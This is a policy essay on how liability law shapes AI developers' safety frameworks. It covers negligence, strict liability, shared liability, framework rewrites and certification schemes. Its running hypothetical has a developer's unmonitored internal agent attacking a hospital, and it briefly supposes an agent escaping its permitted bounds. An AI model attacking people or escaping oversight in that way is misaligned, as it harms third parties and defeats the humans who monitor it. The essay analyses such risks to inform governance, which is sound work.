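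Suppose instead that a criminal attacks the hospital using a model D has released. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for making a crime possible, especially when the danger is severe and foreseeable. In 2008, for example, Florida's Supreme Court recognized a duty to keep anthrax secure against theft. But the hospital would also have to show that the attack would probably have failed without D's model. If there was a 60% chance that the criminal would have succeeded with a competitor's model, the claim fails for the same reason as the claim about monitoring.

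The hospital may not even be able to show which model the criminal used. D can keep logs if it runs the model on its own servers, but there may be no record if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this somewhat, because a jury may consider that choice careless.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

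A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it could owe. Such a developer has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Suppose developer D's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year (0.001 × $500 billion). If D spent $100 million a year to remove the risk, society would be $400 million a year better off.

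But D has only $50 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore $50 million a year (0.001 × $50 billion), so a developer that thinks only about money skips the precaution. Even if the victims proved every fact at trial, they would still be $450 billion short.

The assumed harm is not implausibly large. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, and its shares would presumably be worth much less if it caused a catastrophe.

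Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may also become more reckless after causing a ruinous harm. Because it has little left to lose, it may take further risks before the court rules against it, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Negligence gives a developer in this position a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, as Ramakrishnan argues. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $30 million a year and halves the risk to 0.05%. Under strict liability, it reduces D's expected loss from $50 million to $25 million, so D saves less than it spends. Under negligence, if D can be confident that a court would consider the precaution reasonable care, its expected liability falls from $50 million to nothing, so D saves more than it spends.

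In practice D could not be so confident, but its lawyers could still argue inside the company that following the framework would improve the chance of surviving a lawsuit. They could not argue this if D had to pay regardless of how careful it was. D would still not spend $100 million under either rule, because it could save at most $50 million.

### The case for strict liability

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers pay for the harm it causes however careful they are. Neither the 40% estimate nor the size of D's team would then matter.

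Weil argues that courts examine too little of what developers do when they apply negligence law. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that follows the industry's best practices may escape liability in the same way, even though nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to wait until better safeguards exist.

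Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is broader than this. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A jury could reason the same way about an AI model. Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer would pay for every harmful use of its models while much of the benefit went to others, so it might withhold useful abilities. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. Weil's reply works only if developers can collect enough of the benefit through their prices, which is doubtful for models they give away.

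Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem either, as Weil accepts. His solution is to award punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If 100 accidents like the hospital's occurred for every $500 billion catastrophe, a court could charge D a hundredth of the $450 billion that D could not pay after a catastrophe. D could afford the resulting $4.5 billion per accident.

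The arithmetic is sound, but $4.5 billion is more than 110 times the hospital's loss. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which suggests a limit of about $360 million here. Juries would also have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened. If near misses are rare, as Weil acknowledges, even very large awards may not deter the worst risks.

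The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, published a model bill for state legislatures in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on developers for any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months;
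- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that released its weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

One damaged hospital would probably not meet these thresholds unless a court counted the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. To exceed $1 billion, D's agents would have to cause the same loss at 26 hospitals in a year. The hospital could still sue for negligence, because the bill preserves those claims. But it does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims of the largest catastrophes might win in court and still not be paid.

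Under either proposal, liability for the harm would not depend on the framework. The framework could still matter to punitive damages, which usually require recklessness or worse. A plaintiff would have a good case for them against a developer that had described a danger in its framework and promised a safeguard but never built it. For harms below the model bill's thresholds, the framework would play the same role in negligence claims as it does now.

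### Making competitors pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other leading developers should pay the rest, a rule he calls shared residual liability. US states use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

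Suppose D has five competitors, each also with $50 billion in assets. After the $500 billion catastrophe, D pays $50 billion and the competitors pay up to $250 billion, so the victims recover up to $300 billion instead of $50 billion. D's own expected loss is still $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the $100 million precaution. But its competitors now face an expected loss of $250 million a year from D's models. They would gain by contributing $50 million or a little more toward D's precaution, or by pressing D to adopt it.

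This scheme could give frameworks a larger role than strict liability would. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, arrange outside audits and perhaps insure one another, with the basic coverage open only to companies that meet minimum standards. A promise to monitor all internal agents could become a term of such an agreement. D would then owe that duty to five companies with the expertise to check its compliance and a strong financial reason to do so.

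One objection is that D will take more risks if others have to pay. Friedman answers that D should lose everything it has before its competitors pay anything, and that the public currently bears whatever D cannot pay. A harder objection is that a single accident could bankrupt the whole industry, including its most careful members. The formula makes this seem less fair, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care. A cap on each company's contribution would reduce the risk of bankruptcy. US nuclear law has such a cap. After a sufficiently serious accident at any reactor, all reactor operators must contribute up to a fixed amount. But a cap would also weaken companies' incentive to watch one another.

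Competitors that agree on when to delay a model may also violate antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. The scheme would also depend on ordinary liability law, because D's competitors would owe nothing until a court had held D liable. Under a negligence rule, the victims of a catastrophe would have to prove, as the hospital must, that better monitoring would probably have prevented it.

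## How liability could change what developers write

A developer worried about liability can change its practices or rewrite its safety framework, and rewriting is usually cheaper. Five more analysts would cost Developer D $1.5 million a year, while a lawyer could replace "all agents" with "appropriate agents" in a few minutes. If developers mostly chose to rewrite, their frameworks would become worse evidence for victims like the hospital, and the public would learn less about how the companies work.

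### How a cautious lawyer might rewrite D's framework

Suppose D's framework contains the six promises below, and D asks a lawyer to reduce its exposure before it publishes the next version.

| Effect of the edit | D's promise | The lawyer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer promise | "We monitor all our internal agents." | "We monitor our internal agents as appropriate." |
| Lower promise | "The safety committee meets every month." | "The safety committee meets at least once a year." |
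| More room to revise | "We will keep these safeguards in place." | "We may change these safeguards at any time, including in response to competitors' conduct." |
| Disclaimer | "We commit to reporting misbehavior to the committee." | "We aim to report misbehavior to the committee. This document creates no obligations." |
| Paperwork in place of safety | "An analyst investigates every alert." | "An analyst completes a record of every alert." |
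| Less research | "We test whether our agents can escape their permitted bounds." | "We carry out the tests that the law requires." |

Vague wording would help D more against an attorney general than against the hospital. An attorney general could disprove D's claim to monitor "all" its agents by finding one that nobody monitors, but would need an expert to prove that D's monitoring was not "appropriate". D owes the hospital reasonable care with either wording, so the hospital would mainly lose a piece of evidence, D's own statement that monitoring every agent was practical.

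Weakening the promise helps D most under a law like SB 53, because D would then comply by holding one meeting a year. But if an agent attacked the hospital after the edit, the hospital could still show the jury both versions of the promise and ask why D no longer thought monthly meetings worthwhile. Reserving a right to change the safeguards makes it harder to argue that D misled anyone by dropping one, but it does not excuse D for advertising a safeguard it has already dropped.

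The disclaimer would probably protect D less against the hospital than any other edit, because the hospital never agreed to it. D cannot escape a duty to strangers by announcing that it has none. Disclaimers can encourage openness, however. In October 2024, Anthropic published detailed plans for future safeguards as "non-binding descriptions", hoping that others working on similar systems could learn from them. It might have published less if it had had to treat every detail as a promise.

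Paperwork can make D less safe by taking time away from responding to alerts. An analyst who receives 1,000 alerts a day and spends two minutes recording each one needs more than 33 hours a day for the records alone. The records might impress a court, but only until it considered what D had done about the alerts.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for dangers in their products, because the results may alarm customers. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits strengthens these reasons. A developer that tests its models thoroughly can cite the testing as proof of reasonable care. But the results may help a victim prove that a model caused an injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Such knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages.

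Suppose D has a 5% chance each year of causing the hospital's $40 million loss, and the hospital would have a 30% chance of winning in court. D's expected liability is $600,000 a year (0.05 × 0.3 × $40 million). D then runs a test, finds a weakness and partly fixes it, which cuts the chance of an attack to 3%. But if an attack still happens, the hospital can show that D knew about the weakness, so its chance of winning rises to 80%. The expected harm has fallen from $2 million to $1.2 million a year, but D's expected liability has risen to $960,000 (0.03 × 0.8 × $40 million), so D could have expected to pay less if it had not run the test.

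These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. For example, if D could fix the weakness completely, the test would pay for itself. Liability discourages research most when a test is likely to find a problem that the developer cannot fully solve, which is common in AI safety.

Negligence law covers dangers that a company should have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defense. But the hospital would have to prove what D would have found in a test that D never ran.

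Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI. US regulators can make chemical and car manufacturers test their products or disclose hazards, but AI developers face no requirements as demanding. Developers also have so much of the relevant expertise that everyone else relies on them to discover the risks. California and the EU now require some risk assessment, but developers still have considerable freedom to choose which dangers to study in depth.

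Strict liability would not solve this. The victim would no longer have to prove that D was careless, but evidence of what D knew could still increase punitive damages. Evidence that D's model caused the harm would cost D even more, because the victim would have little else to prove.

### How liability could improve frameworks

A company may struggle to prove that it kept a vague promise. D could prove that its committee met twelve times by producing the minutes, but it would find it harder to prove that its monitoring was "appropriate". Companies therefore have the most reason to make precise promises when they bear the burden of proof, as under Germany's § 831 or the British procedures defenses.

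One of Anthropic's goals included a deadline and a performance comparison that a court could check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic reported finishing on October 6, having compared its automated system with bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11. But Roadmap goals are not binding, which may have made Anthropic more willing to be precise.

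Och advises companies to keep their AI policies "realistic, risk-tiered and demonstrably implemented", rather than to avoid having them. A company could follow this advice by hiring enough people to keep its promises or by promising only what its existing staff can do.

Liability also gives developers a reason to agree on common standards. If D and all its competitors promised one analyst for every 200 alerts a day, D could defend itself by showing that it met that ratio. A court could still find the whole industry careless, but D would be in a stronger position than if it had chosen the ratio alone. A safe harbor would strengthen this incentive by making the protection more certain.

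Safety staff may also gain influence, because under negligence law a developer's lawyers can argue that precautions offer some protection in court. Ramakrishnan adds that when lawyers can't make this argument, businesspeople and programmers, who may be less cautious, make more of the decisions.

D's head of monitoring could use the same argument to ask for five more analysts. D's leaders might still prefer to edit the promise, particularly if D is liable only for breaking it. If D must take reasonable care regardless of what it has promised, editing the promise leaves most of its liability in place, so hiring the analysts becomes a better use of money.

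### What developers have changed since 2023

Anthropic's commitment to pause has changed the most visibly. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made what it called a "public commitment to a concrete framework". In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. By May 2025 the commitment was more specific. Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented" a higher security standard if a model in training was at least as capable as one that already needed that standard.

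In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on its competitors. It will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one;
- it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

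If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. By July 2026, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

These commitments are much harder to enforce than the 2025 one. A claimant could have tested that one by comparing a model's capabilities with Anthropic's security. Now the claimant would also have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors' models and safeguards, including unreleased ones. A single competitor with weak safeguards can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

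Anthropic also removed some numbers. In May 2025 it expected its security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or related tasks, but the February 2026 policy gives no percentage. Its examples of a catastrophe changed from "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" in 2023 to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" in 2026, and a court would find the later wording harder to measure. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold margin between its current models and dangerous ones with "informal estimates", after finding that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that margin.

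Other changes made the policy more demanding. The February 2026 version introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But it also replaced its promise to give unredacted copies to all regular-clearance staff with a promise to give them to at least 200 employees.

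OpenAI's April 2025 revision was similarly mixed. Under its 2023 framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. If OpenAI relaxes its requirements because of a rival, it has to meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change.

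OpenAI also stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion. Under the old rule, a rating one level higher would have blocked a release. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. At the same time, it added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their capabilities.

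The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, the danger that D neglected. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take additional measures. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

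All three developers have therefore made some precautions depend on what their competitors do. This kind of condition matters less in a negligence case than in a case about a broken promise. D could cite its competitors' carelessness as evidence of industry practice, but it could not use the condition in its own framework to excuse its conduct.

### What explains the edits?

Competition, technical learning and fear of liability can all lead a developer to make the same edit. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses while others continue and those with the weakest protections set the pace. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It justified its looser testing rules in 2024 on technical grounds, saying that research can quickly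 make specific methods outdated. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes that year's revision as providing a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

A company has little reason to announce that it edited a document for fear of lawsuits, so these explanations do not rule out a legal motive. Legal requirements have clearly influenced where developers put their promises. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect and noted that it was using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". OpenAI (2026) leaves its internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" in the Preparedness Framework. Keeping such promises out of the statutory documents could reduce exposure under SB 53, but it could also just keep a technical policy readable.

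Some evidence suggests that developers had reasons other than liability for changing their frameworks. Anthropic loosened its testing rules and Google DeepMind added its condition about competitors before California enacted SB 53. A lawyer who wanted only to reduce Anthropic's legal exposure would also have been unlikely to recommend regular reports admitting that its models pose significant risks. Competition seems the most likely reason for the clauses that mention competitors, although those clauses also make a lawsuit against the developer harder to win.

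A weaker promise does not always lead to weaker precautions. On November 30, 2026, nine months after withdrawing its old commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic might have paused releases under any version of its policy, but if it had not, the current version would have made it harder for anyone to sue.

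Drafts and internal emails would be better evidence of developers' motives than the published frameworks. Researchers could also compare revisions made before and after a court first holds a developer liable over its framework, but no court appears to have done so yet.

### Legal rules that could counter the harmful incentives

Vague wording and disclaimers would help D much less if courts expected reasonable care from every developer, whatever it had published. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further by imposing penalties or extra damages after certain catastrophes. A developer would owe them if it had not used a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly caused the harm. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. Deleting its promise to monitor agents would not protect D from such a rule if a comparable developer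 monitored its own agents.

The drawback is that D cannot know in advance how many analysts a jury will consider enough, and one wealthy competitor's experiment could become an expensive requirement for everyone. Competitors might also become more secretive about their precautions or pressure one another not to adopt them.

*Required minimum content.* To discourage lower promises, a legislature could require every framework to state how many alerts each analyst handles and how often the safety committee meets, and could set a minimum standard for each. Even without a minimum standard, D could no longer cut its team without changing a published number. But such rules can become outdated quickly. If AI systems begin to read most alerts, the number of alerts per human analyst may be a poor measure of safety, and to comply, D might keep analysts it no longer needs. Developers may also treat the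 minimum as all that anyone can expect of them.

*Reasons for weakening a promise.* SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes within 30 days of making them. A stricter law could require developers to publish the old and new wording side by side, with their supporting evidence, before the change takes effect. Anthropic's explanation for sharing unredacted reports with fewer employees is a useful model. It wrote that the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. That explanation is specific enough for a reader to disagree with, which would have been difficult if Anthropic had mentioned only "flexibility".

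However, a developer that must justify every weakened commitment may promise less to begin with. It may also keep a bad rule because changing it would look suspicious. GovAI researchers thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other developers would use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Publishing the reasons for revisions would make such excuses easier to spot.

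*Protection for candid internal review.* If D's analysts expect a jury to read their reviews, they may fill in harmless forms instead of writing honest criticism. US law protects some reviews for this reason. California shields the records of hospital committees that review doctors' work, and federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. But courts have been reluctant to create a general privilege for companies that examine their own safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of safety committee meetings held on the ship before his accident. A federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes, partly because companies already have good reasons to hold such meetings.

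A developer can get some protection by having its lawyers commission a review, because communications with lawyers for legal advice are generally confidential. But the engineers who need the results may then have less access to them. A new privilege could protect opinions but not facts, so the hospital could still see the alert logs, the staffing tables and the dates of meetings. It could not see a memo warning that the team was too small, though that memo might be the hospital's best evidence of what D knew.

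*Protection for later safety improvements.* US courts generally do not treat hiring analysts after the attack as proof of earlier carelessness, because otherwise companies might delay improvements until their lawsuits were over. An improvement may also reflect what the company learned from the accident. Baron Bramwell, an English judge, objected in 1869 to the idea that the world must have been foolish before because it gets wiser as it ages. The same reasoning would apply to any stricter rules in the new framework that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes.

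This rule has several limits. If D claimed that better monitoring was impossible, the hospital could show that D introduced it a week later. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident into evidence, even when they exclude the repairs that followed. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, because a mass manufacturer would be unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits.

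More importantly for AI, the rule covers only precautions a company takes after the injury in question. Suppose one of D's agents escapes in March without harming anyone, D strengthens its framework in April, and another agent attacks the hospital in June. The hospital can use the April revision to show D knew of the danger. A legislature could extend the rule to improvements after near misses, but the hospital would then lose some of its best evidence of foreseeability. The extension should not protect D if D responded to the March escape by weakening its promise.

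*Penalties for not investigating.* Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages when a developer is liable for an injury and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not have independent experts regularly investigate such risks. In the earlier example, D expected to pay $600,000 a year in damages without the test and $960,000 with it. Damages for an untested agent would have to rise by more than 60% before D expected to pay less in damages with the test than without it, and by still more to cover the cost of the test and the repair.

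But a developer pays these extra damages only if somebody discovers the harm, sues and wins, and not investigating makes that less likely. A court would also have to decide how much investigation was enough, which could encourage D to commission many superficial studies. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully correct the incentive not to investigate, so he wants laws requiring developers to investigate risks and empowering independent parties to check that they do. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator at D could have noticed that the safety committee never met, but D would have had to trust an outsider with its most sensitive information.

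## Evidence from medical malpractice and corporate compliance

Nobody can measure how liability over a safety framework would change AI developers' behavior until a court imposes it. Other fields have more experience giving private standards legal force. American states have changed the standard of care for doctors, and a few have promised to protect doctors who follow written guidelines. For decades, US companies have been able to reduce their liability by having compliance programs.

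### When the standard for doctors changed

Malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other doctors do. The older rule required a doctor to match the customary practice of doctors nearby, but most states replaced it with a national standard in the second half of the twentieth century. Because medical practice varied greatly by region, the new rule required much more of some doctors and less of others. States switched at different times, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

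In 2013, the law professor Michael Frakes published a study of treatments and tests in childbirth and heart care. He measured how far each state's rate was above or below the national rate. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap shrank by 30% to 50%. For example, if a state performed cesarean sections in 30% of births and the national rate was 20%, a 40% reduction in the gap would bring the state down to 26%. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards* (2015), which Frakes wrote with two co-authors, found that counties' surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties.

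Doctors evidently changed what they did, but Frakes (2013) found no sign that patients' health had changed. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2015) then used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to try measures tied more closely to the quality of care. About sixteen states adopted the national standard in that period. Frakes and Jena separated the states where quality had started out below average from those where it had started out above. They also looked at states that had capped damages for pain and suffering.

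| Measure (a fall is an improvement) | National standard, low initial quality | National standard, high initial quality | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7.6% | +5.2% | +0.8% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | −54.5% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −39.6% | +5.0% | −7.8% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −40.3% | +11% | −4.9% |

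These percentages are changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls. The 40.3% drop in delivery complications, for example, is actually about 33%. Even so, care improved considerably where the law began to require more, while the changes where it arguably began to require less were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Hospital deaths were a possible exception, but most of that rise came before the law changed.

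The figure for avoidable hospital stays is suspiciously large, and it fell to between 26% and 35% when Frakes and Jena weighted the states differently. Each group also had few states. In the published version of the paper, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude only that quality "may improve" under a higher standard. Still, they found no sign that the low-quality states were already catching up before their rules changed, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the improvement.

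The caps on damages had little effect on quality. A cap reduces what a patient can win without changing what the doctor has to do, so Frakes and Jena compare it to changing the fine for speeding instead of the speed limit. They suggest that a standard based on custom requires most doctors only to keep practicing as they already do, whatever the penalty. Most doctors also have insurance, and their premiums usually do not depend on their own record.

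If developers responded as doctors did, a court could achieve more by requiring Developer D to match its more careful competitors than by raising the damages for falling below the usual standard. But D might have to pay most of the hospital's $40 million itself, so it may care more about the amount than an insured doctor does. Doctors in the low-quality states could also copy methods that already worked elsewhere. D can do the same if three of its competitors have one analyst for every 200 alerts, but it has no method to copy if no developer can reliably contain its agents.

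The results from the high-quality states weakly suggest that a low legal standard would not make careful AI developers less careful. But competition may put more pressure on developers than on doctors. A doctor who takes more care than the law requires probably loses few patients as a result, whereas Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its commitment to pause.

### Safe harbors that doctors hardly used

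A safe harbor protects a defendant who has met a stated standard. In 1990, Maine created one for doctors in obstetrics and gynecology, anesthesiology, radiology, and emergency medicine. A participating doctor could defend a malpractice suit by proving that he or she had followed an approved guideline. Committees made up mostly of doctors chose the guidelines, borrowing heavily from national medical associations, and the state licensing board then adopted them as regulations.

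One guideline covered neck X-rays after car accidents. Emergency doctors were ordering them for almost everyone who arrived strapped to a board, although a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs almost never has a fracture. The guideline let doctors skip the X-ray for such patients with less fear of a lawsuit.

*Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reviewed Maine's experiment and several others for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Five years after Maine began, insurers had reported one claim in which a doctor relied on a guideline. By the time the project lapsed around 2000, no doctor had used the defense in court. The 22 guidelines covered an estimated 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state, and some had become outdated. Defense lawyers also worried that a doctor who cited a checklist would impress a jury less than one who described careful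 judgment, and they did not want to be the first to test the statute.

Florida had a similar project for cesarean sections from 1994 to 1998, and its evaluators knew of no doctor who had used the defense. Minnesota made approved guidelines an absolute defense in 1992 but did not renew the program. Minnesota now forbids parties to introduce guidelines from certain local review committees as evidence.

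A later study in Oregon suggests that wider coverage would not have changed many outcomes. Researchers reviewed more than 900 closed malpractice claims and asked how each would have ended under a safe harbor. According to Mello and Kachalia, less than 1% would have changed in the doctor's favor. Relevant guidelines existed for only about 15% of the situations, and doctors who had followed one had usually won anyway.

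The same study found that following guidelines would have done more good than arguing about them in court. Ubel (2014), a physician and behavioral scientist, points out that 41 of the patients would have escaped harm if their doctors had followed the guidelines. In 14 cases, the guidelines would probably have helped the patient win, but only if patients could use a guideline against a doctor who ignored it. Maine did not allow that unless the doctor had brought up the guideline first.

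A guideline on monitoring internal agents would protect D only if it existed before the attack and covered what went wrong. Such a guideline is least likely to exist for the first accident of its kind. A legislature could avoid this problem by protecting any developer that an outside body has certified as careful overall, as the main AI proposals would. But that would also protect decisions that nobody had examined.

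### Do compliance programs reduce violations?

Safe harbors for companies raise a further problem, because a company can imitate good organization. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that US law encourages this by reducing liability for companies with "effective" compliance programs. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of these programs, such as a code of conduct or a training course, and courts have difficulty telling afterward whether a program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a program, keep breaking the law and pay a smaller penalty when prosecutors catch it.

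Krawiec does not think most managers are this cynical. But she points out that managers sometimes benefit from misconduct while the company bears most of the losses, so they may prefer a weak program even when a strong one would be better for the company. Companies that already behave well can also waste money on a standard program. They have to buy one because some violations are inevitable in a large organization and the law treats companies without one harshly. Krawiec adds that the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programs have an interest in how courts interpret vague requirements.

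She concluded from the research available in 2003 that compliance programs did not deter misconduct and might exist largely for show. Later studies have had more mixed results.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programs led to more women and Black people in management. Training managers about bias was among the least effective measures. Making a committee or a staff member responsible for progress produced the broadest gains, and training worked better where somebody was responsible. The study measured who became a manager, not whether the company broke the law, but D's safety committee was supposed to provide the same kind of responsibility.

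Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen (2009) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Formal compliance systems made some difference to how the businesses managed compliance in practice, but managers' values and available resources also mattered. The businesses assessed themselves, so the real effect of the systems may be smaller.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) used regulators' records to check whether companies kept their promises. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

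None of these researchers could assign programs at random. Careful companies may be more likely both to adopt a good program and to obey the law, which would make programs look more effective than they are. Companies may also adopt a program because they are already in trouble, which would make programs look less effective.

Evidence on Italy's organizational models and the British procedures defenses seems thinner still. A UK government survey in 2015 found that about four in ten smaller exporters had introduced anti-bribery procedures, but that does not show whether they paid fewer bribes. The Skansen verdict established that one company's controls were inadequate, and the ThyssenKrupp case established that another's existed largely on paper. But each decision concerns a single company, and to learn whether such controls reduce violations, researchers would need to compare many companies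 with and without them.

D's monitoring team and safety committee are the kind of outward signs that Krawiec describes. A judge who read only D's framework might think D was well organized, but the committee's minutes would correct that impression. If D learned to expect requests for minutes, it could hold a ten-minute meeting every month to produce them. To detect this, a reviewer would have to understand the alerts and ask why the committee had done nothing about the backlog.

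### Certification in exchange for immunity

Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom want specialists to make this judgment before an accident. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, and the two plans have much in common.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose to have one of these bodies check whether it met "a heightened standard of care". A certified developer could not be sued in tort over its customers' misuse of its models unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the body's license.

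Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly. Oversight would also cover a company's research practices, its internal processes, and the models it uses only internally. Such a certifier could examine D's staffing and ask for its minutes. It could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

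The immunity would not protect D from the hospital's claim, because D itself was running the agent that attacked the hospital, and no customer misused it. If a criminal instead attacked the hospital with a model that D had released, and D was certified, the hospital could recover from D only if it proved at least gross negligence. The hospital would still have a claim against the criminal, but the criminal probably could not pay $40 million.

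Fathom's version could affect the original claim. MeriTalk reports that Fathom wants "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers that volunteer, and wants the certificate to count in a developer's favor if someone sues it for negligence. Fathom's chief strategic officer, Andrew Freedman, objects that in a negligence suit a jury may have to reconstruct what a developer did ten years earlier and decide whether it was careful enough.

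The hospital's case would depend on how much legal weight the certificate carried. If the certificate were only evidence, the jury could weigh it against the idle committee. If it created a rebuttable presumption that D was careful, the hospital would have to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that the certifier never asked for the minutes. If the presumption were irrebuttable, D would win even if everyone now agreed that the certifier had made a mistake. Mello and Kachalia describe a similar choice for doctors who follow a guideline, but even under the strongest version, the patient can still argue that the guideline did not apply to the case. The hospital could not make that argument against a certificate that covered the whole company.

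The best argument for immunity may be that it would make developers more willing to look for dangers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be fully open about their practices. In the earlier example, D's expected liability rose when a test found a weakness that D could only partly fix. With full immunity, D's liability would be zero whether or not it ran the test, so it would no longer lose by testing. But D would also have no liability to reduce by fixing the weakness, so the certifier would have to require both the test and the repair.

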